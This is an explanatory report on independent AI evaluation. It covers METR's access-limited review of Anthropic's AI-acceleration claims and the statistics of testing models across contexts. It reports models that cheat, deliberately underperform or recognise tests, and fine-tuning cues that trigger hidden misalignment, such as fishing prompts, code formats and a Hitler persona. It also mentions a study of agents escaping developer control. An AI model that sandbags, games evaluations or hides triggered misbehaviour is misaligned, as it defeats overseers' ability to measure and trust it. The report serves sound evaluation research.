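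METR's earlier work gives a clearer example, because newer models played no obvious part in it. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the same risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An expert inside Anthropic could have raised the same objections, but they might never have reached the public.

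McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which suggests that METR mainly told the public what some people at Anthropic already believed. This is still valuable because METR's staff had less reason than Anthropic's to believe it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said after reading the report that he had been seriously wrong. The estimates of people who had followed the company closely from outside were too low, and the confidential evidence moved them towards what Anthropic's staff had been reporting.

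### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The removed material included the detailed description of the data METR had seen and, according to Mowshowitz, METR's analysis of what might slow progress down.

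In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It did both, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

In this evaluation, METR controlled its methods and reached its own conclusions, and McCandlish agrees that it had "complete independence" to do so. But outsiders can't follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, so they can't check whether METR reasoned well. METR acknowledges this and says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. METR's ties to Anthropic therefore matter more than they would if readers could check its reasoning.

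The argument over Ord's 1.4 shows how redactions limit debate. Ord criticised the benchmark analysis because it was the main evidence he could see. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, so Shlegeris may well be right, but Ord and other outsiders can't check. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and other experts would be most useful in assessing evidence of that kind.

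Outsiders could still check some of the work. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine the gap between Anthropic and other developers. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. An independent check by a sceptic is valuable, but this one covered only the public part of the case.

Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could state that, apart from removals noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. A developer can often describe how it monitors its agents without helping competitors much, but explaining why its research has sped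 up largely means describing techniques that competitors would want to copy.

That gives some support to Anthropic's argument that the details would have helped other developers. There are several ways to narrow the gap without publishing the secrets. A second evaluator could read the full 100-page report and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis, which may contain new facts but can't replace an outside check on METR's reasoning.

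Evaluators are not always asked to judge what a developer leaves out. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which it only summarised, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. Readers of a favourable review should check whether the evaluator assessed what was withheld, because a review that didn't is little evidence that the redactions were proper.

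### What each level of access allows

An evaluator without any special access can work only from what a developer publishes. In July 2026, a METR researcher used Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' output (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every standard economic model he applied implied that the agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he was right, doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because a shortage of something else, such as computing power for experiments, may limit it. With access to Anthropic's records, METR could estimate the pace of progress directly.

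Different kinds of access support different claims and carry different risks for the developer.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What she may still miss | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | How it responds in the situations she tries | Whether it held back or recognised the test | Little, if the model is already on sale |
| The model's written reasoning | Signs that it cheated or deliberately did badly | Anything the model didn't write down | Text that a rival could use to train its own model |
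| The model's internals | Signs of knowledge or suspicion that don't appear in its replies | What an unfamiliar signal means | Theft of the model, if she holds a copy |
| Training data and records | Whether the model practised on similar tests, and what changed between versions | Anything the records leave out | Methods that competitors could copy |
| Staff interviews and internal documents | Why the company believes its own claims, and who inside disagrees | Whether staff are candid or mistaken | Plans and unpublished results |

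Query access is nearly enough for the shop owner, who wants to know how often a released model makes false promises. An evaluator can find out by posing as her customers. Access to the training data would help mainly if she suspected that the developer had trained the model on the same conversations it used for the test.

Queries are weaker evidence of what a model can't do than of what it can, because a low score could mean that the model held back. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of that reasoning helped METR determine that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR still had to rely on OpenAI's word for the answers,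 but a false answer to a specific written question is riskier for a company than a vague paragraph in a system card, so a checklist has some value even when nobody can verify every reply.

An evaluator can have a more privileged form of this access and still lack a more basic one. In the autumn of 2026, METR saw confidential records about Anthropic's unreleased models, but it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It could analyse their scores but couldn't give the models a new task to check whether the scores were deserved. An evaluator with only an ordinary account can give new tasks to any model on sale.

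METR therefore independently analyzed numbers that the developer had produced. Anthropic also decides which tests go into its index. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post by an analyst who now works on Epoch's original index, notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that the earlier models' scores changed slightly as a result. There may have been a good practical reason for the change. METR looked at sample tasks and the answers that graders used, and it tried the analysis with different benchmarks, which reduces the concern about Anthropic's control over the index. METR would have reduced it further by running even a few of the tests itself on the unreleased models.

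Security risks rise as the material developers share with evaluators becomes more useful. Any outsider who knows how a company trains its models could leak this, deliberately or by accident, and every extra copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen. Developers can limit the risk with cooling-off periods, and by making evaluators use company hardware on company premises, as Anthropic does with METR's embedded team. Anthropic also limited what METR could ask in the autumn interviews. They agreed beforehand on a wide range of topics that excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

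These precautions also weaken the evaluation. An evaluator who can't take data away can't easily have a colleague check it, and one who can't ask about a sensitive subject may not find out that it was the important one. But a leak could speed up other developers and worsen the risk she came to assess, so an evaluator who cares about that risk has her own reason to accept some limits.

### When deeper access brings deeper dependence

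Evaluators who see only a company's published summary depend on the company to summarise fairly. Deeper access removes much of that dependence, but evaluators then need the company's help to interpret what they find. METR considered the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely to be the people who knew most about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. They met METR's staff frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR could hardly have understood the records in eleven weeks without them, but their explanations could also have shaped how METR understood those records, even if both researchers were honest.

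METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that finding, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. If the project had ended in September, METR might have told the public something different. A developer could exploit this by sending reassuring files first and delaying the rest until the evaluation ended. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, and METR says it received more information from the company than it had expected.

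METR also used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis, so it relied on Anthropic's products to study Anthropic. Claude could have misjudged its own contribution in that analysis, as it could have when it rated tasks for Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. METR could test for this with little effort by repeating a sample of the analysis using another company's model.

Deep access doesn't seem to have made METR more agreeable, at least in this case. After seeing Anthropic's private figures, METR said the August report understated the acceleration, which went further than Anthropic had in public. It also disclosed that its own team disagreed, which an evaluator trying to please a client would have little reason to do. But one case can't show how evaluators will behave when a finding would hurt the developer more. Anthropic was already calling on the industry to slow down,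 and evidence that AI is accelerating supports that position.

An evaluator can protect her judgement by writing down what she thinks the raw data mean before she hears the interpretation of the developer's staff, and then recording anything that changes her mind. She can also record every request she makes, whether it was refused, and how long the answer took. A separate team without her access or her friendships with the staff could review her reasoning, although the developer would have to trust more people with its secrets.

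An outside evaluator still needs an invitation. Anthropic asked METR to examine its data and could have decided not to. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its board, could also have requested an outside review of the August report. The Trust had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which he urged it to use that power next time. An evaluator called in by the trustees would at least have answered to someone other than the managers whose claims she was checking, but she would still have needed those managers to give her access to the files.

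## What a test in a single context measures

An evaluator could avoid every conflict of interest described so far, read all the developer's files, and still test the shop's chatbot only with short, polite messages in English. She would be reporting her 2% honestly, and it would be correct for those messages. How well it applies to the chatbot's other conversations depends on how much the chatbot's behaviour varies with context.

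Let c stand for a context and p(c) for the chance that the behaviour occurs in it. For false promises, p might be 2% for short polite messages and 30% for long angry ones. People who ask how often a model misbehaves may want any of three quantities:

- p at one particular context
- the average of p over all the contexts in which people use the model, with each context weighted by its share of use
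- the maximum of p over some set of contexts

A single-context test estimates only the first of these, however many trials it includes.

The shop owner mostly needs the average, because she can use it to estimate how many improper refunds to expect. If she has 2,000 conversations a month and the average is 1%, she should budget for about 20. But the average holds only while the share of each kind of conversation stays the same. Suppose customers learn from a web forum that the chatbot grants a refund to anyone who claims a staff member has already agreed to it. More of them will try it, and the average will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

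A safety claim may need to rest on the maximum probability of harmful behaviour across contexts, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the context in which it is most likely to help. A low average over ordinary users offers little protection. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each individual query elicits a given behaviour. It tracks the highest of these probabilities as a measure of how close a model is to producing the behaviour, and forecasts how risk grows as more people use the model.

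A maximum is meaningful only if the evaluator states which contexts it covers, such as those that real customers might plausibly create. Over every conceivable message, the maximum is probably close to 100% for most chatbots, because a customer could order the chatbot to repeat the words "you will get a full refund".

### How 300 trials can miss a problem

Suppose the chatbot makes false promises only to customers who insist that a staff member has already agreed to the refund. These customers account for 5% of conversations, and the chatbot makes a false promise in 20% of those. Its average rate of false promises is therefore 1% across all customer conversations, and its highest rate for any group of customers is 20%. An evaluator who knows none of this can run 300 trials.

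| How she uses the 300 trials | Chance that she sees no false promises |
|---|---|
| All in one context, without insistent customers | 100% |
| 300 conversations drawn at random from real use | About 5% |
| 30 in each of ten contexts, including insistent customers | About 0.1% |
| 30 in each of ten contexts, without insistent customers | 100% |

A conversation drawn from real use has a 99% chance of containing no false promise, so the chance that all 300 contain none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. With insistent customers, each conversation has an 80% chance of containing none, so the chance that all 30 contain none is 0.8 to the power of 30, or about 0.1%.

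After 300 trials without a false promise, the evaluator could state with 95% confidence that the rate in that context is below 1%. She would be right, since the true rate there is zero. But anyone who applied this bound to the chatbot in general would not expect that some customers get a false promise one time in five.

Testing ten contexts works best if the evaluator already suspects the right one. If she picked ten contexts at random, in proportion to their use, she would leave out the insistent customers about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). If she had no idea where the problem was, she would do much better to spread her trials over 300 random conversations. But random sampling is poor at finding rare contexts. If insistent customers accounted for only 0.5% of conversations, she would miss the problem about 74% of the time with 300 random conversations, but would find it as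 reliably as before with 30 trials aimed at those customers.

The random draws estimate the average directly, and she should expect about three false promises in 300. The ten-context test should produce about six, or 2%, which is twice the true average because insistent customers made up a tenth of the test but only a twentieth of real use. To correct this, she has to weight each context's rate by its share of real use, and she needs the shop's records to know those shares. A shop about to launch its first chatbot has no such records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests that developers build test sets from past usage or run a small beta test, in the hope that future queries will resemble past ones.

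### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

A list of rates for ten contexts doesn't explain why the chatbot gives way in one of them, so it's hard to predict what will happen in an eleventh. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure how behaviour depends on particular features of the context. It treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are stable properties defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would probably break if someone hit it hard enough. An experimenter can measure its fragility by varying the force and recording how the chance of breaking changes, without knowing why glass shatters.

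They write the quantity to be measured as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the context's features, π, and the system's properties, θ. This is p(c) with the context broken down into features that an evaluator can vary one at a time.

The account also offers a way to tell capabilities from propensities. A capability varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation, while a propensity varies with incentives, such as how well the user justifies a request or whether anyone seems to be watching. An evaluator should suspect a lack of capability if false promises become more common when the delivery dates are harder to work out, and a propensity if they become more common as the customer gets more upset. She has to vary difficulty and pressure separately, because a long angry message may both increase the pressure and make the delivery date harder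 to find.

Voudouris and colleagues think the usual methods don't measure dispositions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and its average score mixes many kinds of difficulty. To show the problem, they imagine people without a theory of heat who want to know the temperature of a cup of tea. These people dip eight indicators into it, including a piece of chocolate and their own hands. Five of the eight react, so they conclude that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which indicators they happened to have.

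Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, covers only the few contexts the testers thought of. Its results can't show whether a model misbehaves only under contrived provocation or would also do so readily in ordinary use.

Voudouris and colleagues have three further objections to both methods:

- Scores often don't separate the model from its system prompt and safety filters. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, but a test of the box and glass together measures something else.
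- Many tests have no defensible link to the property they are supposed to measure. A review of 445 benchmarks found that nearly half targeted something with a contested or missing definition.
- Neither method works where people can't judge the answers, or where the test itself would be dangerous.

They propose that evaluators first specify which system they are testing, then hypothesise which features of the context matter. Next, evaluators should rate those features on a scale without looking at the model's performance, since calling a message "difficult" because the model failed it would be circular. Finally, they should vary the features and measure how the chance of the behaviour changes. For the chatbot, an evaluator might write messages at five levels of insistence and find rates of 0%, 0%, 1%, 6% and 20%. From these rates and the shop's records of how insistent its customers are, she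 could calculate the average rate, the maximum rate, or the rate at a level between two she had tested.

This proposal's weakness is that it needs a good theory, which Voudouris and colleagues concede AI research doesn't have yet. A poor theory could mislead the evaluator. If she believed that anger was what mattered, she might test five levels of anger, never have a customer claim that the staff had agreed, and get a flat curve at 0%. Voudouris and colleagues' own illustration shows how hard it is to keep a definition fixed. They introduce it as a measurement of honesty under pressure, but they propose to count how often the model gives advice it is supposed to withhold.

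Their criticism of benchmarks also applies less to some uses than others. They accept that the average score on a representative sample converges on the expected rate for similar questions. If the evaluator draws her sample from the shop's real conversations, that rate is what the owner wants. She needs a theory only to predict behaviour in contexts she can't sample, such as next year's customers or a task too dangerous to test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest predicting behaviour on dangerous tasks from harmless ones that share the same features, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without testing it to catastrophic failure.

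Other researchers are trying to build scales for propensities that work across many tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a generic set of propensities, because results can't be compared when evaluators invent new ones for each problem. In the model it builds on, a system should succeed on a test item if its propensity falls within that item's range and nothing else affects the outcome. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports that considering propensities as well as capabilities improves predictions of how systems perform, which suggests that distinguishing the two has some practical value.

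### Comparing models across contexts

The shop owner may want to choose between several models rather than measure one. If an evaluator tests them all in a single context, the model that does best there could do worse than others elsewhere. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in the 1960s, is a way to estimate how serious this problem is. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) uses the example of a writing test. A student's score depends on how well she writes, but also on which essay question she gets and who marks her essay.

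The theory divides the variance of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are, into parts with different causes. For a comparison of AI models, there are three main parts. V_model is the variance between the models' averages over all contexts. V_interaction reflects how much the differences between models change from one context to another, for example because one model is better with polite customers and another with angry ones. V_error is the random variation between repeated runs. If the evaluator tests every model in the same k contexts and repeats each test r times, the generalizability coefficient is:

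V_model / (V_model + V_interaction/k + V_error/(k × r))

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* applies a similar formula to schools rated by their teachers and interprets the coefficient as how far the results from one set of teachers and questions would carry over to a different set. For AI models, a high coefficient means the evaluator would probably rank them much the same if she tested them in new contexts of the same kind.

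Repeating a test in the same context reduces only the error term. Testing in more contexts also reduces the term for the interaction between model and context.

| Contexts | Repeats in each | Runs per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.85 |

With one context, the coefficient can't rise above 0.40 (4 divided by 10), however many times the test is repeated. Ten runs spread over ten contexts give a better comparison than a million runs in one context.

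These variances are invented, but researchers have found a similar pattern in tests of people. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, studied schoolchildren who did practical science tasks, such as using batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside a sealed box. Trained markers scored the work consistently, but children who did well on one task often did badly on another, so a reliable score required many tasks. Shavelson and colleagues found the same in tests of how well American military personnel did their jobs. In the science tests, scores from watching a child do an experiment also didn't match scores from a computer simulation or written questions closely enough for one method to replace another.

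Early results for AI models support the same conclusion but are much less certain. Using only five models, Hung (2026) estimated in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* that doubling the number of repeats would raise the coefficient for the models' stated preferences from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of question formats would raise it to 0.52. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the coefficient for a combined safety score at 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. As the width of that interval shows, evaluators can't estimate these variances well from a handful of models and benchmarks.

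A high coefficient supports a ranking of models better than it supports a claim about how often a model fails. If angry customers make every model worse by the same amount, all the models make more false promises but their ranking stays the same. For a claim about the failure rate, the evaluator also has to count differences in difficulty between contexts as error. In Brennan's example, with three essay questions and two markers, this lowers the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.68.

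The coefficient also depends on which models the evaluator compares. If she adds a very bad one, V_model rises and so does the coefficient, although she has learned nothing new about the others. Voudouris and colleagues object to some statistical measures of ability on similar grounds, arguing that a system's score shouldn't depend on which other systems are in the study.

Finally, the theory concerns averages, so it is little help in finding a maximum. Insistent customers would barely affect a model's average over a hundred contexts. The evaluator could obtain a coefficient of 0.95 and choose the model with the best average without noticing that it gives in to insistent customers one time in five.

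### When one context is enough

Testing in one context is enough if the model will only work in that context. Suppose the shop used the model only to forward emails to one of six departments, always in English, under the same instructions and with no conversation. Its performance with angry customers in a chat window wouldn't matter. Generalizability theory then treats the context as fixed and counts the interaction as part of the real difference between models instead of as error. With the variances above, one context and 100 repeats would give a coefficient of 0.99 for this narrow purpose, compared with 0.40 for the general one.

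This precision comes from making a smaller claim. Brennan warns that an investigator who treats the essay questions as fixed can't logically infer anything about other questions. If the shop rewrites its instructions or starts accepting emails in Spanish, it has a new context and needs a new test. Few public-facing chatbots are likely to have a use this narrow.

One context is also enough to prove that a behaviour can occur. One confirmed false promise refutes the claim that the chatbot never makes them, and a rate of 20% in one context shows that the maximum rate across contexts is at least 20%. A developer who sees its model complete a cyberattack in one realistic test doesn't need to test nine more contexts before adding safeguards. Red-teaming is well suited to showing that a behaviour can occur, despite its faults as a way of measuring propensities. The evaluator should still read the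 transcript herself, in case the judge mistook a refusal for a promise.

A clean result in one context, by contrast, puts no upper limit on the maximum unless the evaluator has good reason to believe that she tested the worst context. The context with the most pressure may not be the worst one. Voudouris and colleagues warn that propensities may not rise steadily with incentives. A chatbot might refuse the most insistent customer because it recognises extreme pressure as manipulation, yet give way to one who politely mentions that the manager has already said yes.

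## What testing across contexts has found

Researchers have measured how much models' behaviour changes between contexts by keeping a request roughly the same while varying the task, the framing, the earlier conversation or how closely the prompt resembles the training data. The differences they found range from a fraction of a percentage point to nearly 100 points. The largest come from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad behaviour, so they are better evidence that large shifts can happen than of how often they do.

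### Prompts that resemble the training data

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that bad behaviour learned this way can spread. A model they fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The usual test for it is a set of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Researchers have since proposed several remedies, and models treated with them tend to pass the test.

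In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models would still pass if the questions resembled their training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. On the standard questions, the model gave no misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or support for extreme views. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, though neither prompt was about recipes.

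The effect was larger with code. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions, and fine-tuned at least three copies of GPT-4o and of GPT-4.1 on each mixture. They asked each copy the eight questions 100 times, with and without a system prompt telling it to format its answer as Python text. Without that prompt, the models gave almost no misaligned answers, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code.

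| What the researchers trained on | Model | Misaligned answers to the standard questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

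The remedy in the third row, adding good training after the bad, mostly worked. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, or about ten answers out of 2,400, which was still ten times the rate without the prompt.

The fourth row is more surprising because Betley and colleagues had used these training examples as a harmless control. In them, the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Seven copies of GPT-4.1 trained this way passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers when the question was placed in a note about preparing class materials. Seven copies trained on secure code had misalignment rates close to zero with or without the note. GPT-4o showed no comparable rise in this experiment, with a rate of 0.3%, though the first row shows that it isn't immune in general. An evaluator may therefore learn little about one model from a cue that exposes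 another.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model both a general tendency and a tendency tied to features of the examples, such as their format. Adding ordinary chat corrects the general tendency but may not correct the other, presumably because so little ordinary chat looks like code.

The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, in the hope that the model won't learn to do it unasked. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude. In one experiment, the training data included 90 questions answered with details from Hitler's life, all in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 later called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used that format. With the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training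 data, most copies of the model did so in 1% of replies or fewer. But when the researchers included the instruction in the test prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. An evaluator might well have included that instruction to make the model safer. Training runs that differed only in their random seed also produced very different models. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

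Training that looks more like what developers do produced weaker effects. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then repeated the training instruction and asked the standard questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written its own training answers and 21.6% if another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier version of the experiment. The highest rates therefore probably overstate the risk in commercial models.

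Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by Anthropic researchers that is closer to commercial practice. It began with models that had learned to cheat during training. After safety training, their misalignment disappeared from tests that looked like chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. An evaluator would think to run tests like these, so finding the problem didn't require an odd cue.

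An evaluator who had not seen the training data would probably not think to try fishing trips as a cue. The researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen that data, and they doubt that anyone could search all the possible cues without that knowledge. With access to a developer's training records, an evaluator would at least know where to start.

### Good examples that teach a bad habit

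Removing bad examples from the training data would not prevent every failure of this kind. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, on examples that were right in their own setting, such as advice that a researcher should keep her data so that others can check her results. They then asked the models questions from settings where the same advice would be wrong, such as what a mobile app should do with its users' private data. Each of the three areas they tested had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the answers.

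| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before training | Misaligned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |
| Descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3% to 25.8% | 17.0% to 31.4% |

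Each range covers the four models. The increase was smallest for the two Llama models on physical safety, where they were already poor.

Broad safety tests would have missed nearly all of this. After training, none of the models gave misaligned answers to more than 2% of the standard questions for emergent misalignment, and none exceeded 1.6% on a set of 250 harmless requests. The damage was mostly confined to the area that matched the training, although one Llama model trained on dangerous acts also became worse at privacy, where its rate rose from 2.4% to 13%.

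The test questions closely resembled the training examples, so the models might only have been reacting to familiar words. Bakman and colleagues checked this for privacy by rewording the questions to be as different as possible from the originals. They also removed the 20 words that most strongly triggered the learned answers. Both changes lowered the failure rate, but it stayed well above its level before training. Shared wording makes the failure more likely but doesn't fully explain it.

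The researchers also added up to 4,000 general safety examples to the privacy training, but this didn't reliably help. Adding good examples from the affected area did. But to do this, a developer has to know which area is affected, and they can't learn that from a broad test.

These rates are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in commercial models, because the researchers picked pairs of settings where they expected confusion. But they also report the effect in Dolly, an existing public training set. Suppose a supplier had fine-tuned the furniture shop's chatbot on excellent transcripts from a hotel chain whose staff may refund any unhappy guest. Every transcript would pass inspection, but the chatbot could still offer unhappy customers refunds after the shop's 30-day limit.

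### The task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with no special training expresses different preferences when its task changes. They asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15, on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and the other two, life expectancy and democracy, were matters of fact. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Each model received 126,000 prompts.

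Trhlik and colleagues tested whether each model's choices differed by more than chance between every pair of tasks, for every trait. The choices differed in 37% of 300 comparisons, when chance alone should produce about 5%. The share ranged from 15 of 60 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be more sensitive to context, but five models are too few to establish that.

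Their most useful comparison was between changing the task and making smaller changes to the prompt, but they made it on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the researchers changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording, with the same meaning | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature, a setting for how random the answers are | 8 of 150 (5%) |

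The result for temperature is close to chance. An evaluator who tested this model only by rewording her questions would have found its preferences fairly stable.

These percentages show how many differences were detectable, not how large they were. One measure of size is the gap in average rank between countries of the richer Global North and those of the Global South. In a ranking of 15, changing the task moved this gap by an average of 1.9 places on traits that are matters of taste and 0.4 places on matters of fact.

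All five models shifted towards the North, relative to their own averages, when they were given no task, which is how earlier researchers had tested them. A bare question gave a result near the northern end of each model's range, not near the middle, where the model's underlying view might be expected to lie. A developer that tests with an empty system prompt is likewise testing one particular context, which few of its customers use.

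The researchers also had the models choose between 50 outcomes, including saving lives, receiving money and preventing an AI's shutdown. The overall order barely changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. This is to be expected, because most of the list is easy to order. Nuclear war, for example, comes near the bottom whatever the task. Closer choices varied more, and about 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It never did so when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

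Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to a life. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that difference is noise, because the largest of five imprecise estimates will exceed the smallest even if the task has no effect.

Forced choices can also make small changes look large, since a model with almost no preference between two options can switch its choice after a slight nudge. In another experiment, nine models each wrote 2,500 free-form texts, which the researchers scored for emotion and personality. The ranking of the models changed between tasks, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

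### How the user frames the request

A framing effect occurs when a model responds differently to the same concern because the user worded it differently. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026), Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui tested for this with 653 mild, ambiguous worries, such as feeling unsettled without knowing why. They wrote each worry in six ways and gave every version to seven small open models. They recorded how often the replies made claims about the person's feelings that went beyond what the message supported, up to something close to a diagnosis.

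Presenting the worry as a clinical record multiplied the odds of such a reply by about six, and presenting it as an attempt to understand the feeling multiplied them by about three. Adding that the conversation took place in a mental health support setting made no detectable difference.

The size of the effect for individual models is less certain. In the appendix, the rate for Gemma-9B, a Google model, rises from 35% for the plain worry to 96% for the clinical record. The main text gives 63% for the clinical record. That is close to the 61-point difference between the appendix figures, so it may be the increase rather than the rate.

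A bigger problem is that some of the framings change what the person has said. The clinical version begins "Patient reports", which suggests that a professional is writing about somebody else, and a professional may want an interpretation that would be presumptuous to offer the patient. Another version adds a fear that the feeling will damage the user's relationships, which is new information about how serious it is. Even a user who says she is trying to understand her feelings is asking for more interpretation than one who doesn't. The study shows convincingly that framing changes the replies of these small models, but it gives much weaker evidence that the changes were mistakes.

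### What came earlier in the conversation

Most tests ask each question in a fresh conversation, but the shop's customers may write twenty messages in one conversation. Two groups have measured the effect of conversation history with personality questionnaires, in which the model rates how well statements such as "worry about things" describe it. The questionnaires are useful whether or not a chatbot has a personality, because they give researchers many standard items that they can repeat exactly.

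*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024 on 120 items. It presented each item either alone or after all the earlier questions and answers. It also varied details such as the order of the answer options, and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all three versions.

History usually made the answers more consistent. When the researchers changed the order of the options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer to 45% of items without history and 91% with it. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, history raised agreement between differently worded options from 12% to 70%. History sometimes made answers less consistent, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement across different temperatures fell from 40% to 24%.

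But the answers, though consistent, often differed depending on whether the model had conversation history. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo both showed markedly different personality profiles with history than without it. An evaluator could therefore get the same profile in every fresh conversation and still be wrong about how the model behaves in long ones.

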